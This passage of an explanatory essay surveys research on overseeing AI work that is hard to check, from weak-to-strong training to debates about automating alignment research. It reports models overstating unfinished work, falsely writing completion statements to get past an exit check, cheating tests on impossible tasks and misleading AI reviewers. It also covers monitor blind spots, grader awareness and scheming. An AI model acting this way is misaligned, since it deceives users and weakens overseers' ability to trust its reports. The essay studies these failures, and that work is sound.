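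Finally, the researchers tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one with a PGR of 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 may never have been tested in production. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results "vanished in production". That is accurate for this trial, but one failed method is weak evidence that none would work. The researchers think they failed to draw out the production model's preferences because they asked it only for a one-letter choice between two responses, without letting it reason first.

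### No score without the answers

All three scores in the PGR formula are counts of correct answers, and the ceiling also requires a model trained on correct answers. Even the weak teacher learned its task from correct labels. Burns and colleagues say that such labels will not exist for superhuman tasks that people can't evaluate. They checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, and set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks to limit the risk of fooling themselves.

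Developers could not avoid this problem by grading the student against experts' verdicts instead of the truth, because the student would then lose points whenever it corrected an expert's mistake.

This problem already affects reward modelling, the least mechanical task in OpenAI's experiments, where the "correct" answer was the response that people had preferred. A PGR of 1 would mean that the student had recovered human judgement from a weaker source. That would be useful and save money, but it would not show that a student can do better than people.

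A high PGR also doesn't show whether the student's remaining mistakes are scattered or all of one kind. If they are of one kind and developers use the student as a reward model, the model being trained could learn to exploit them.

### Whether proven methods carry over

Anthropic responds that researchers can validate methods on tasks with known answers before using them on tasks without. If its agents found a method that worked across many domains, the company could use it to train models to evaluate "fuzzier" things, such as Claude's ability to plan research projects. If success on tasks with known answers predicts success on tasks without them, the need for known answers during development is no objection.

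There is also some evidence that this approach works. Stronger students outperformed their weaker teachers on language, chess and image tasks, and a method that agents developed using chat responses recovered nearly the whole performance gap in mathematics. The theory helps explain these successes, which makes them less likely to be flukes.

It is hard to recognise when a method doesn't carry over. One of the agents' two methods helped in mathematics but did harm in programming, which the researchers learned by scoring the results against known answers. They could then explain the failure by the student's weak grasp of code. To predict such a failure on a fuzzy task, the developer would have to know how good the model's unaided judgement was, which nobody can measure. Testing on somewhat different examples from the same domain may not be enough either, because several of the agents' shortcuts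 in mathematics and programming also worked on the separate test questions the researchers had included to catch overfitting.

The experiments so far also provide little evidence about human mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest having children of about eight or nine supervise a strong model, which would replace a small model's errors with human ones while still letting researchers check the results. If strong models corrected the children's errors as readily as they correct those of small models, the main worry about imitation would be much weaker. A method that also worked without adjustment on many unrelated tasks, including some where the teachers had misleading habits, would deserve considerable trust on a new task.

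Burns and colleagues describe weak-to-strong training and scalable oversight as complementary. As with a training proxy, developers could use an expensive oversight method on a small sample of the fuzzy task to check whether the student had improved on its supervisors. For the ten safety papers, that method would have to help reviewers find overlaps they now miss, because more labels from the same reviewers working unaided would only measure how well the student had learned to agree with them.

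## Observations of AI systems in use on work that is hard to check

In the experiments on debate, self-grading and generalization, researchers knew the right answers or could compute them, but people who use AI systems for real work usually have no such answers to check against. Their experience is closer to the situation that worries advocates of oversight, but it lacks controls and includes only the faults somebody eventually noticed.

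In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described his experience using Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, two of Anthropic's models, for research and programming. He gave them large, difficult projects and often left them to run on their own, with one agent planning the work and passing tasks to others. The models' reports often made the work sound better than it was. The problem was worst on large or difficult tasks that were not ordinary software engineering and that no program could easily check.

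### Work that looked finished

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for a slow operation. He also wanted to be able to interrupt the program at certain points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The model also added no interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually converted the program, it said it had not.

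When he asked a model whether it had completed all its instructions, it usually said at once that it hadn't. In another project, a model built a set of questions that each required several steps of reasoning, but it included the answer to an intermediate step in the question. When asked to show some of the data, it presented a neatly formatted sample without mentioning any problem, but it immediately pointed out the flaw when asked whether there were any issues.

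These cases support the counterclaim that honest self-reports can make up for weak raters, because the information was available to anyone who asked for it. OpenAI's method of training models to confess is a systematic way of asking.

However, the models were less candid when the truth meant more work. To keep them from stopping early, Greenblatt set up a check that let a model finish only after it had written a sentence such as "I have thoroughly completed the task and gone through the entire checklist". Models sometimes wrote the sentence when it was false. A model might treat a required sentence as a password rather than a claim, so this is weak evidence about honesty, but it is what one would expect if models become less candid when candour means more work.

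Greenblatt also noticed, with less confidence, that the models seemed reluctant to look for flaws in their own work. They preferred narrow tests that were likely to pass, and did surprisingly little testing of whether a whole program worked, even when he asked for it. A model that doesn't look for flaws would have few to report, even if it were sincere. He also almost never saw a model volunteer that it was unsure whether it had done a good job.

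### Reviewers that believed the write-ups

Greenblatt also used separate copies of the model as reviewers. On fairly straightforward work, a reviewer gave a reasonable picture if he told it to be critical and to distrust existing descriptions. On harder work, write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that a model had achieved something it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred, and reviewers missed far more when he hadn't. When the working agents launched their own reviewers, their instructions sometimes led to milder reviews.

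Cheating was hard to spot when it resembled legitimate work. For example, a person who writes code to exploit a security flaw may simulate one part of the attack while working on another. The models did this too, but sometimes presented mostly simulated results as a full success.

The reviewers' assessments also correlated surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because attempts that cheated achieved less but looked better. Suppose that one attempt in five cheats in a way the reviewer doesn't notice, and that these attempts always look better than the others. If a user runs eight attempts and keeps the one the reviewer prefers, the chance of keeping one that cheated is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83 per cent. If the reviewer catches half of the cheating attempts, the chance is still 57 per cent. Keeping the attempt a reviewer prefers can therefore favour the reviewer's mistakes even when nobody is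 training the model.

Greenblatt saw more cheating when he ran several attempts and kept the best. Reviewers also seemed somewhat worse at judging a project's quality when it had already gone through regular AI reviews. He presumes that selecting work to satisfy one kind of review makes it harder to judge with a slightly different kind.

AI reviewers also seem to depend on being told what to look for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release in April, describes an AI monitor that reads records of coding agents at work inside the company and grades any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. On 21 records that people had graded as 3, the monitor gave at least a 3 in 97.6 per cent of readings. OpenAI then tested it on misbehaviour whose description had been removed from its instructions. The monitor still graded 95 per cent of the serious cases as at least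 2, but fewer than half as 3.

Staff mainly read records graded 3 or 4, so they would have missed most serious cases of an unfamiliar kind. OpenAI is developing further stages of monitoring to alert staff to unusual records with lower grades. The monitor detected that something was wrong in nearly every case, which is encouraging, but these were kinds of misbehaviour that people could recognise and label.

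### Why the models might behave this way

Greenblatt guesses that developers graded hard-to-check tasks poorly during reinforcement learning. If a grader marks down visible failures but overlooks omissions, a model can score higher by silently skipping a part it might get wrong. The parts that models skipped fit this explanation, since they were typically the harder ones, where mistakes were more likely and a program couldn't easily check the result. He explains the reluctance to test in the same way, since a failed test may have lowered the reward.

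The argument about mistaken ratings predicts this behaviour. But Greenblatt is inferring how developers trained the models from the models' behaviour, which could have other causes. Opus 4.5 often ended its work just before it reached the limit on how much text it could handle at once. It may have learned to do so from training that penalised length or cut off long attempts. Better raters would not have removed that incentive to stop early, though they might have prevented the model from claiming that it had finished. Other failures may come from a lack of skill. Greenblatt also doesn't know how much of the behaviour would remain if developers corrected every reward in their current training tasks.

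His evidence is limited to his own experience. He says his way of using AI probably makes these problems more common and easier to see, and that people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming would encounter them much less. The kind of work he did changed around the time Opus 4.6 came out, so he can't easily compare it with Opus 4.5. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less but was also less competent on loosely specified or hard-to-check tasks. He gives few numbers, though he says he had seen Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of task.

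### Developers' figures on impossible tasks

Developers can count such failures by setting tasks that nobody could complete honestly. Anthropic gives its models impossible programming problems and measures how often they cheat the tests, with and without an instruction not to. All Things How, a technology website, gives the rates for Opus 4.7, and *Section 4a*, a web page of notes on an Anthropic system card, gives those for Mythos Preview. Both compare them with Opus 4.6:

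| Model | Cheating with no instruction | Cheating when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

All of these rates are multiples of 2.5 per cent, which would fit 40 attempts in each condition. If so, only three attempts separate Mythos Preview from Opus 4.7 when both have the instruction, so their order means little. The instruction makes a much larger difference to Opus 4.7, which cheats in 13 fewer attempts with it. A model that cheats far less when told not to must be able to recognise much of what counts as cheating. This rules out the innocent explanation that it can't tell a cheat from a solution, but without the instruction it may still have innocently assumed that the user wanted it to pass the tests.

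OpenAI's figures concern false claims of success. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and in 29 per cent of samples the model claimed to have completed it, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 10 per cent for GPT-5.3 Codex. These rates are not comparable with Anthropic's, because a model can cheat and admit it, or fail without cheating and claim success.

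OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 showed no deceptive behaviour on Apollo's other tests of covert action. It was also the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that didn't deliberately underperform on any of the relevant tasks. GPT-5.5 therefore made more false claims of success without being more deceptive across the board, whereas one might have expected a general plan to deceive to show up in the other tests too. These results deserve some caution, however, because on one test of deliberate underperformance, the model's written reasoning showed at least moderate awareness of an alignment test in 52 per cent of the samples where it had a reason to score badly.

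Any claim of success on an impossible task is false, so the rates are easy to measure, but these tests can't measure how often a model oversells work whose quality is in dispute. Greenblatt also objects to judging progress by such tests because, in his experience, models misbehave most on tasks near the limit of their ability. Results on a fixed set of tasks may therefore improve as models become more capable, even if their behaviour on the hardest work does not. He found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less well behaved than he would have expected from Anthropic's descriptions. He attributes this partly to his unusual use of them and partly to Anthropic fitting its models to its own measures, and he suspects that commercial incentives or other biases may also have contributed.

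### Forecasts and newer models

Greenblatt thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that within a year the exact behaviour he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models, and a 45 per cent chance that it would have virtually disappeared. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree, programs can't verify the result, and checking the work may not be much easier than doing it.

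Developers' reports on newer models are mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reports that the model was much less likely than any earlier one to leave flawed code unreported. Greenblatt expected this kind of improvement, since flaws in code are relatively easy to confirm. The card also gives five examples of the model falling short of human researchers. Anthropic labels two of them as fabrication and two as skipping a check that would have taken little effort.

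When Anthropic assessed a later model, Opus 5, it found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 has a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. These results come from different measures, so they don't form a trend, and none of them covers the disputed, hard-to-verify work on which Greenblatt expected the problem to last.

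### Whether people can still rate the work

Greenblatt found the faults he describes by running the code, inspecting the results, or asking the model. People could therefore judge these outputs with enough effort, which fits Hubinger's view in 2025 that models' work was still checkable. The difficulty was how much effort checking took, as with the office-cleaning robot.

Accounts like this can't show whether some outputs are already beyond human judgement, because a user who receives work with a flaw that nobody can recognise will remember it as a success. If the research agent's ten safety papers appeared in such an account at all, they would be an example of a project that went well. Greenblatt discovered that a model had set up some computers incorrectly when he tried to use them. But an overestimate of how strongly ten papers support a conclusion may never cause a visible failure, or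 may cause one only after people have relied on the conclusion.

Developers' tests of research skill can't show how well a model does on work that people can't check. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 41 bugs from its own research experiments. Experienced researchers had originally taken hours or days to resolve each one, so OpenAI had known answers to mark the model against. The model's median score was 50.5 per cent.

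With a mechanical check, nobody has to rely on a model's own account of what it achieved. In one test, GPT-5.5 searched for security flaws in widely used software, such as web browsers, in campaigns lasting several days. OpenAI treated crashes only as leads. For any stronger claim, it required reproducible evidence and proof from a verifier outside the model's control.

The model found credible leads but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. It was weakest at deciding which leads deserved more effort. A verifier can show that an exploit works, but it can't show whether the model was right to abandon a promising lead. Even a project with a verifiable result can contain decisions that are hard to check, and raters who judge those decisions separately can't use the verifier to check their judgments.

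### Error, habit or intent

A misleading report may come from a mistake that the model believes, a habit that training has reinforced, or an intention to deceive. Greenblatt favours the second explanation. He suspects that the models have "subconscious" drives to make their work look successful, combined with motivated reasoning, rather than a coherent hidden goal. He hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, though he calls some of the false statements at the exit check clear lies.

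The model's quick admissions when he asked about unfinished work have more than one possible explanation. The model may have known all along that the work was incomplete, or the question may have prompted it to check for the first time. Ren and colleagues would take the model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, but that answer comes after the report and can't establish what the model believed while writing the report.

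Asking the model about its motives doesn't help much. Opus 4.5 sometimes justified stopping by citing time constraints that didn't exist. When Greenblatt questioned this, it said it had been looking for an excuse. He gives that reply little more weight than he would give the opinion of another AI that had read the same record, because he doubts the model has enough insight into its own workings.

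The model's written reasoning may be better evidence. When OpenAI told GPT-5.5 to alter its reasoning in particular ways, such as avoiding certain words, the model succeeded only 0.2 per cent of the time when the reasoning ran to 50,000 characters. A model this bad at controlling its reasoning would probably find it hard to disguise a plan there. But the reasoning can be incomplete. On some medical questions that included a patient's own diagnosis, GPT-5.5 treated the diagnosis with caution in its reasoning and didn't visibly use it as evidence, yet became more likely to choose it as the answer. There was no sign that the model was hiding the diagnosis's influence.

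This evidence may become less reliable with newer models. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as one of the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. In assessing Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that the model tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded. Anthropic also found preliminary evidence that the model was sometimes aware of a grader without saying so. The effects on the model's behaviour appeared modest.

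Whether such systems count as honest depends partly on the definition. The report on the asynchronous code misled mainly by omission, which a report can do without containing a lie in Ren and colleagues' sense. Apollo's broader definition of covert action includes strategically omitting information that users would consider important. Greenblatt would call a human colleague who behaved like these models "pathologically dishonest", but he cautions that traits that occur together in people may not do so in AI systems.

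Many of the AI reviewers seem to have believed another model's misleading write-up and sincerely reported that the work was good. A developer who used their verdicts as rewards would reinforce misleading write-ups.

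## Expert arguments about how much risk remains without scheming

Experts still rely mostly on argument to predict what happens when honest AI systems do work that nobody can check, because users can't report flaws they never notice and experimenters can't score answers when nobody knows the correct ones. Experts can use arguments to show that a bad outcome follows from certain assumptions even if nobody intends it, and which assumption matters most, but not how often those assumptions hold. Agreement between experts is also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they comment on one another's drafts. Bowkis and colleagues thank both Leike and Hubinger for reviewing their paper, and Hubinger thanks Leike in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

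### A convincing assessment that is wrong

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on making their successors safe. Agent N and its human colleagues study Agent N+1 and produce an "overall safety assessment", which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. At first, people set the research directions and assemble the evidence themselves. Later, they act more like a funding body reviewing the work it has paid for.

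Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be convincing and wrong even if the agents producing it have no hidden goal. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. The first agent could be scheming and sabotage the research, or nobody could find a way to make the next agent safe, in which case developers would at least know they had failed. Even if the agents producing the assessment are not scheming, the agent it wrongly clears may be.

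Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can safely put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to measure stand-ins, such as answers on honesty tests or signals inside the model, and then judge what the results imply. People often get such judgments wrong. Later experiments usually expose these mistakes in physics, but less reliably in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. An overoptimistic safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

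Giving agents only the well-defined tasks would not avoid this. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to construct, and how to interpret and present the results. These small decisions affect what people conclude from the experiment.

### Ten studies with one assumption in common

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that the agent's ten papers might all assume the "persona selection model", a framework for understanding how AI agents behave. The following numbers are invented to illustrate how much a shared assumption can matter. Suppose reviewers start with a 20 per cent probability that the new agent is scheming. An agent that isn't scheming passes every study. A scheming agent passes a study half the time if the study's main assumption is true and every time if it is false, because the study then can't detect scheming. Each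 assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false.

A scheming agent passes any one study with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55. If every study has its own separate assumption, the agent passes all n of them with probability 0.55ⁿ. If they share a single assumption, the probability is 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.1. When the new agent passes every study, the remaining probability that it is scheming is as follows:

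| Number of studies | Separate assumptions | One shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 2.4% |

Reviewers who examined the ten studies one at a time would find them equally reliable in both columns. But the risk is nearly forty times as high when the studies share the assumption, and more studies of the same kind can't bring it below 2.4 per cent. If the assumption is false, the ten passes contain no information and the risk is still 20 per cent, while reviewers who treated the studies as separate would report 0.06 per cent.

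In the example, the reviewers only have to notice one assumption, but real studies can be related because the same model wrote them, the same people reviewed them, or they use similar methods. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be interdependent even when no two of them are correlated. Suppose two methods each fail half the time, independently, and a third fails whenever exactly one of them does. No two of the methods are correlated, but the outcomes of any two determine the outcome of the third.

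The relations between papers can also change suddenly. For example, many papers might assume that Agent N+1 can't manipulate its own training, and if it learns to, they all fail at the same time.

An agent could simplify the problem by picking out a few key papers, but people would then have to trust its judgement of which papers matter. Safety engineers have proposed mapping the dependencies between claims with Bayesian belief networks, which record how the probability of one claim affects that of another. This could prevent much of the overconfidence in the example, provided that someone thought to include the shared assumption in the network.

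### Why reviewers may miss more of an AI system's mistakes

Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI research to be worse, besides the tendency of training to favour errors that reviewers miss. An agent may make mistakes that no person would make and no reviewer would look for. It might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they could also recognise a test from less visible signs.

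Copies of one model have the same parameters and training, which makes their errors more alike than those of separate human teams. They can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. Eventually, a solution may rest on concepts that people can't understand. Agents may also design the metrics that other agents optimize for, and a flaw in one metric would then affect all the research that relies on it.

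Some of these reasons have more support than others. Experiments with AI judges have already found strongly correlated errors, and training against weak raters has repeatedly produced work that fools them. The claim that AI will produce solutions nobody can follow is a prediction about future systems. Unfamiliar mistakes might even be easier to catch once reviewers learn what to look for, as the file name suggests. Because agents might make fewer errors to begin with, these reasons also don't establish that AI research will contain more undetected errors overall, and Bowkis and colleagues say only that it could.

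### What oversight would have to add

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do hard fuzzy tasks reliably, and that ordinary human feedback can't teach them to. This makes scalable oversight necessary unless developers can rely on generalization from an easier training proxy. But they doubt that existing oversight methods are good enough.

Most scalable oversight methods divide a hard question into easier ones. Experts may still disagree about a smaller question, such as how relevant an experiment on a particular test model is to whether Agent N+1 is scheming, but dividing the question helps if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole. They then have to combine the answers. This is straightforward in the original form of debate because the conclusion follows from its parts by deduction. It is harder in a safety assessment, where the parts are probabilities that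 depend on one another, as in the ten studies.

Bowkis and colleagues propose having an agent periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies that convey as much of it as possible. A second agent would read only the new studies and be scored on how accurately it predicts the conclusions of the old ones. People could then read everything the assessment relied on. However, because the score rewards matching the old conclusions, a false assumption behind all of them could survive. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing how well agents forecast sets of correlated events, which would directly measure their skill at combining evidence against known outcomes.

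### Whether a human-level researcher would be enough

Leike agrees that nobody knows how to oversee a superintelligence. In *Alignment is not solved*, he compares the task to improving a score on a test that you can't look at and don't fully trust. He plans to build and check only a human-level alignment researcher, so people wouldn't have to solve this problem themselves. He argues that if people can work out how to align a superintelligence, so can a model that is as good as they are at alignment research. On this view, overseeing superhuman work is secondary for now, though it will still need a solution later.

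Leike expects that such a model might have poor judgement about which research is worth doing. Developers could train it on examples of good judgement, or let it try many ideas and filter the results. They could also have models replicate the most interesting findings many times. He adds that these decisions take up only a small fraction of his team's research time, so automating the rest would still help a great deal.

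In a reply beneath the post, a reader objects that human science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, not because each researcher has excellent judgement. A field staffed by copies of one model would lose that protection. The reader also doubts that people could find the important judgements and check them separately. A model writing new code makes dozens of them, such as what to plot and which patterns to point out, and people can't check them all. Human writing now helps to anchor these judgements, but the reader expects its influence to weaken as models surpass people, leaving people's unreliable preferences to shape more of them.

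The reply exposes a weakness in relying on replication. Repeating an experiment can reveal a lucky result or a coding error, but copies of a model that misinterpret the result in the same way will agree every time. Using models from several companies might help, though AI judges from seven model families still shared many of their errors.

This is a weaker objection to Leike's claim that people can check the work of a researcher who is no more capable than they are. They would not need to examine every small decision if serious mistakes usually showed up in the results. Bowkis and colleagues deny that mistakes in safety assessments usually show up this way, so the disagreement is partly about how often a wrong conclusion has visible effects.

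Hubinger, who works with Leike at Anthropic, supports handing research to models but gives four reasons why people still have to study the hard problems. Automation will probably be gradual, so people may still be doing much of the work when those problems arrive. The automated researcher must itself be aligned. People who haven't worked on a problem can't give a model useful feedback on it. If companies are racing each other, there may not be enough time to leave everything to the end.

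Hubinger argues that overseeing a smarter system is hard because people cannot obtain the ground truth. When they can read a record of what a model did and see the problem, they can correct it and try again. They cannot do this when the model's actions are too complex or its errors too subtle. He therefore considers scalable oversight necessary, and wants methods that can improve without people supplying the right answers. He lists it alongside eight other lines of work, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He argues that a more capable model may be better at behaving well during a test, but not clearly better at avoiding thoughts about the test, which interpretability might detect. Detecting such thoughts would help more with deception than with an honest model's mistakes.

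Hubinger doesn't say how much risk would remain if models were honest. The probabilities of catastrophe in his essay all concern ways a model might become misaligned. In early 2024, he gave the highest, 20 to 25 per cent, to training on long-term tasks that reward gaining resources and power. His argument supports the need for oversight but doesn't imply that honest mistakes are the larger danger.

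### Which research people can evaluate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* because he thinks much of this research resembles what he calls normal science. He distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In normal science, people also have to interpret experiments, but they can test an interpretation's predictions. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people reach a view by thinking and arguing, and can't then check it with an experiment.

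He thinks humans have a good record in normal science and a fairly weak one in conceptual research. A large part of alignment research is experimental, and he expects people to evaluate that part about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. Companies will also want AI systems to do research in those fields, which gives them a commercial reason to solve the same evaluation problems. This only partly reassures him, because mistakes in other fields may be less dangerous and the solutions may arrive too late.

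Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. People who judge a colleague's paper often have good reason to believe the colleague was trying to do good research. They may have less evidence of this kind about an AI system, and would then have to examine its output more closely. Establishing that a model is honest would supply some of the missing evidence.

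He is cautious about scalable oversight for very difficult work. A huge team of untrained online workers probably could not evaluate a new string theory result, even if AI systems debated it for them. Experts judging research far beyond their abilities might be in the same position. But evaluating research at the level of top human experts should be much easier, and he thinks that will be enough for the first automated researchers. Those researchers could then run many experiments to improve oversight, interpretability and predictions of how models generalize, which would help people evaluate the conceptual work. Interpretability and predicting generalization become more important where oversight fails.

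Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than it first appears. He acknowledges that a safety case for even a human-level AI researcher is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk. He thinks this step probably won't require major conceptual advances at that level. Bowkis and colleagues think combining the evidence is hard enough that it could lead to a catastrophic mistake even if every individual study is sound.

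A more modest case for oversight holds even if people can judge the work. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that researchers will often be able to rate a few outputs themselves, but only slowly and at great expense. It compares this with finding prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, which people can do but not fast enough to test every change to the model. Better oversight would then be useful because it saves effort, as with the office-cleaning robot.

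### Solutions that only look right

In *The case against AI control research*, John Wentworth criticizes AI control, which tries to prevent harm from AI systems that may be working against their developers. He worries more that AI systems will, without malice, produce "slop", meaning research that looks good but is wrong. In a passage quoted under *Anti-slop interventions*, he imagines a lab that adopts a false solution to the problem of aligning superintelligence, speeds up its AI's self-improvement, and learns of the mistake too late.

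He illustrates this with AI-generated pictures of baby peacocks with small fanned-out tails. Real chicks look nothing like that, but the pictures seem plausible to anyone who has never seen one. Finding the error requires looking at a real chick, and developers will have no real superintelligence to look at before they need the solution. The overselling that Greenblatt described at Redwood Research is a milder case, because he could usually find the fault by checking.

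A commenter on *Anti-slop interventions* objects that an AI that produces slop is in effect just mediocre, and that a more powerful, aligned one would help people make fewer mistakes. That is plausible only if the model gets better at being right, rather than just at satisfying its judges.

If Wentworth is right, control matters less than getting correct research, and people need some way to recognise a wrong solution. His argument doesn't imply that scalable oversight will provide one. His dispute with Buck Shlegeris, who works on control, remains unresolved. Wentworth wrote in the comments that they had found where they disagreed, but that neither had argued strongly against the other's central claim. Control researchers also reject the idea that their field is only about preventing attacks. One replied that the field includes getting useful research out of scheming AIs, although most studies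 so far have dealt with the simpler problem of preventing catastrophes.

Some sloppy work might be fixable without better judging. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI that largely wants to help, but whose drive to score well makes its safety work too sloppy to reduce risk. Developers could satisfy that drive in some easy way, so that the AI had less reason to chase the score and could focus on the work. The paper presents this as a fallback, because it would be better not to create the drive at all. If the approach worked, the AI might stop hiding flaws it knew about, but it would still miss others.

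### Less useful or more dangerous

Flawed ratings might only make AI systems less useful, or they might also make the systems more likely to scheme. Rohin Shah, who leads alignment and safety work at Google DeepMind, discussed these possibilities with other researchers after Zach Stein-Perlman posted Shah's explanation of debate on the Alignment Forum. Shah had said the broader aim was to provide a reward signal that an AI cannot hack. He hoped this would reduce misalignment, especially reward hacking but probably also scheming.

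One commenter, unnamed in the available copies of the discussion, thought the most important reason for research on scalable oversight was instead that models are less useful to their developers when they exploit flawed rewards. The commenter agreed that bad rewards raise the chance of serious misalignment, but didn't expect the effect to be overwhelming. The commenter also didn't expect a model that merely exploits its reward to cause a catastrophe, because earlier models would have exploited similar flaws with bad but less serious results, and people would have noticed.

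Shah replied that he was quite uncertain how much bad rewards encourage scheming, and that the effect could be large. He was less worried, but still worried, about a model that only optimises a flawed reward. He agreed that such failures would not be a surprise, but he didn't expect scheming to be one either. He also linked usefulness to safety. If debate gets better work out of a given model, developers can do the same job with a smaller one, and he thinks smaller base models are less likely to scheme.

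They also disagreed about whether debate would help train an AI monitor, which watches another AI for dangerous actions. The commenter said that real examples of such actions are so rare that developers have to create artificial ones, whose correct labels they already know. A reply suggested using debate to train a general reasoner and then asking it to act as a monitor, or using debate to find artificial examples that are not actually dangerous. The reply attributed much of the disagreement to different attitudes towards research, with one side more willing to back a method that had a broad argument behind it and the other wanting a few compelling applications first.

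Shah explained his uncertainty about scheming further in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026). He accepts that developers could easily train a model to be deceptive by accident, and says this may even be likely. But he expects reinforcement learning to cover tasks lasting a week or a month at most. The model would most naturally learn to seek a high score over that period, which is very different from an ambition to take over the world. He knows of no argument that rules out deception extending from short tasks to longer ones, but it isn't his default prediction. Rob Wiblin, who recorded the interview in December 2025, summarises Shah's view as being that catastrophic misalignment is plausible but unlikely.

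Shah still takes oversight seriously. He first worried about AI because he thought people would struggle to follow the arguments of superhuman models, and he says that success with current systems is little evidence about that problem. He thinks researchers can study the difficulty of oversight in advance and make progress on it. In *rohinmshah's shortform*, he also rejects the claim that no method in DeepMind's safety paper could work for powerful AI, and names "amplified oversight", his term for scalable oversight, as one of the clearest exceptions. He values oversight both for getting better work and for reducing the chance of scheming, while the commenter values it mainly for getting better work.

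Even if the commenter is right, an honest model could still cause serious harm, because people may rely on it to judge whether another system is safe, and a less useful model might judge wrongly. The developers might also have no earlier failure to warn them. If Agent N overestimated the strength of the evidence that Agent N+1 was safe, and Agent N+1 happened to be safe anyway, the developers would trust the same method more when they assessed Agent N+2.
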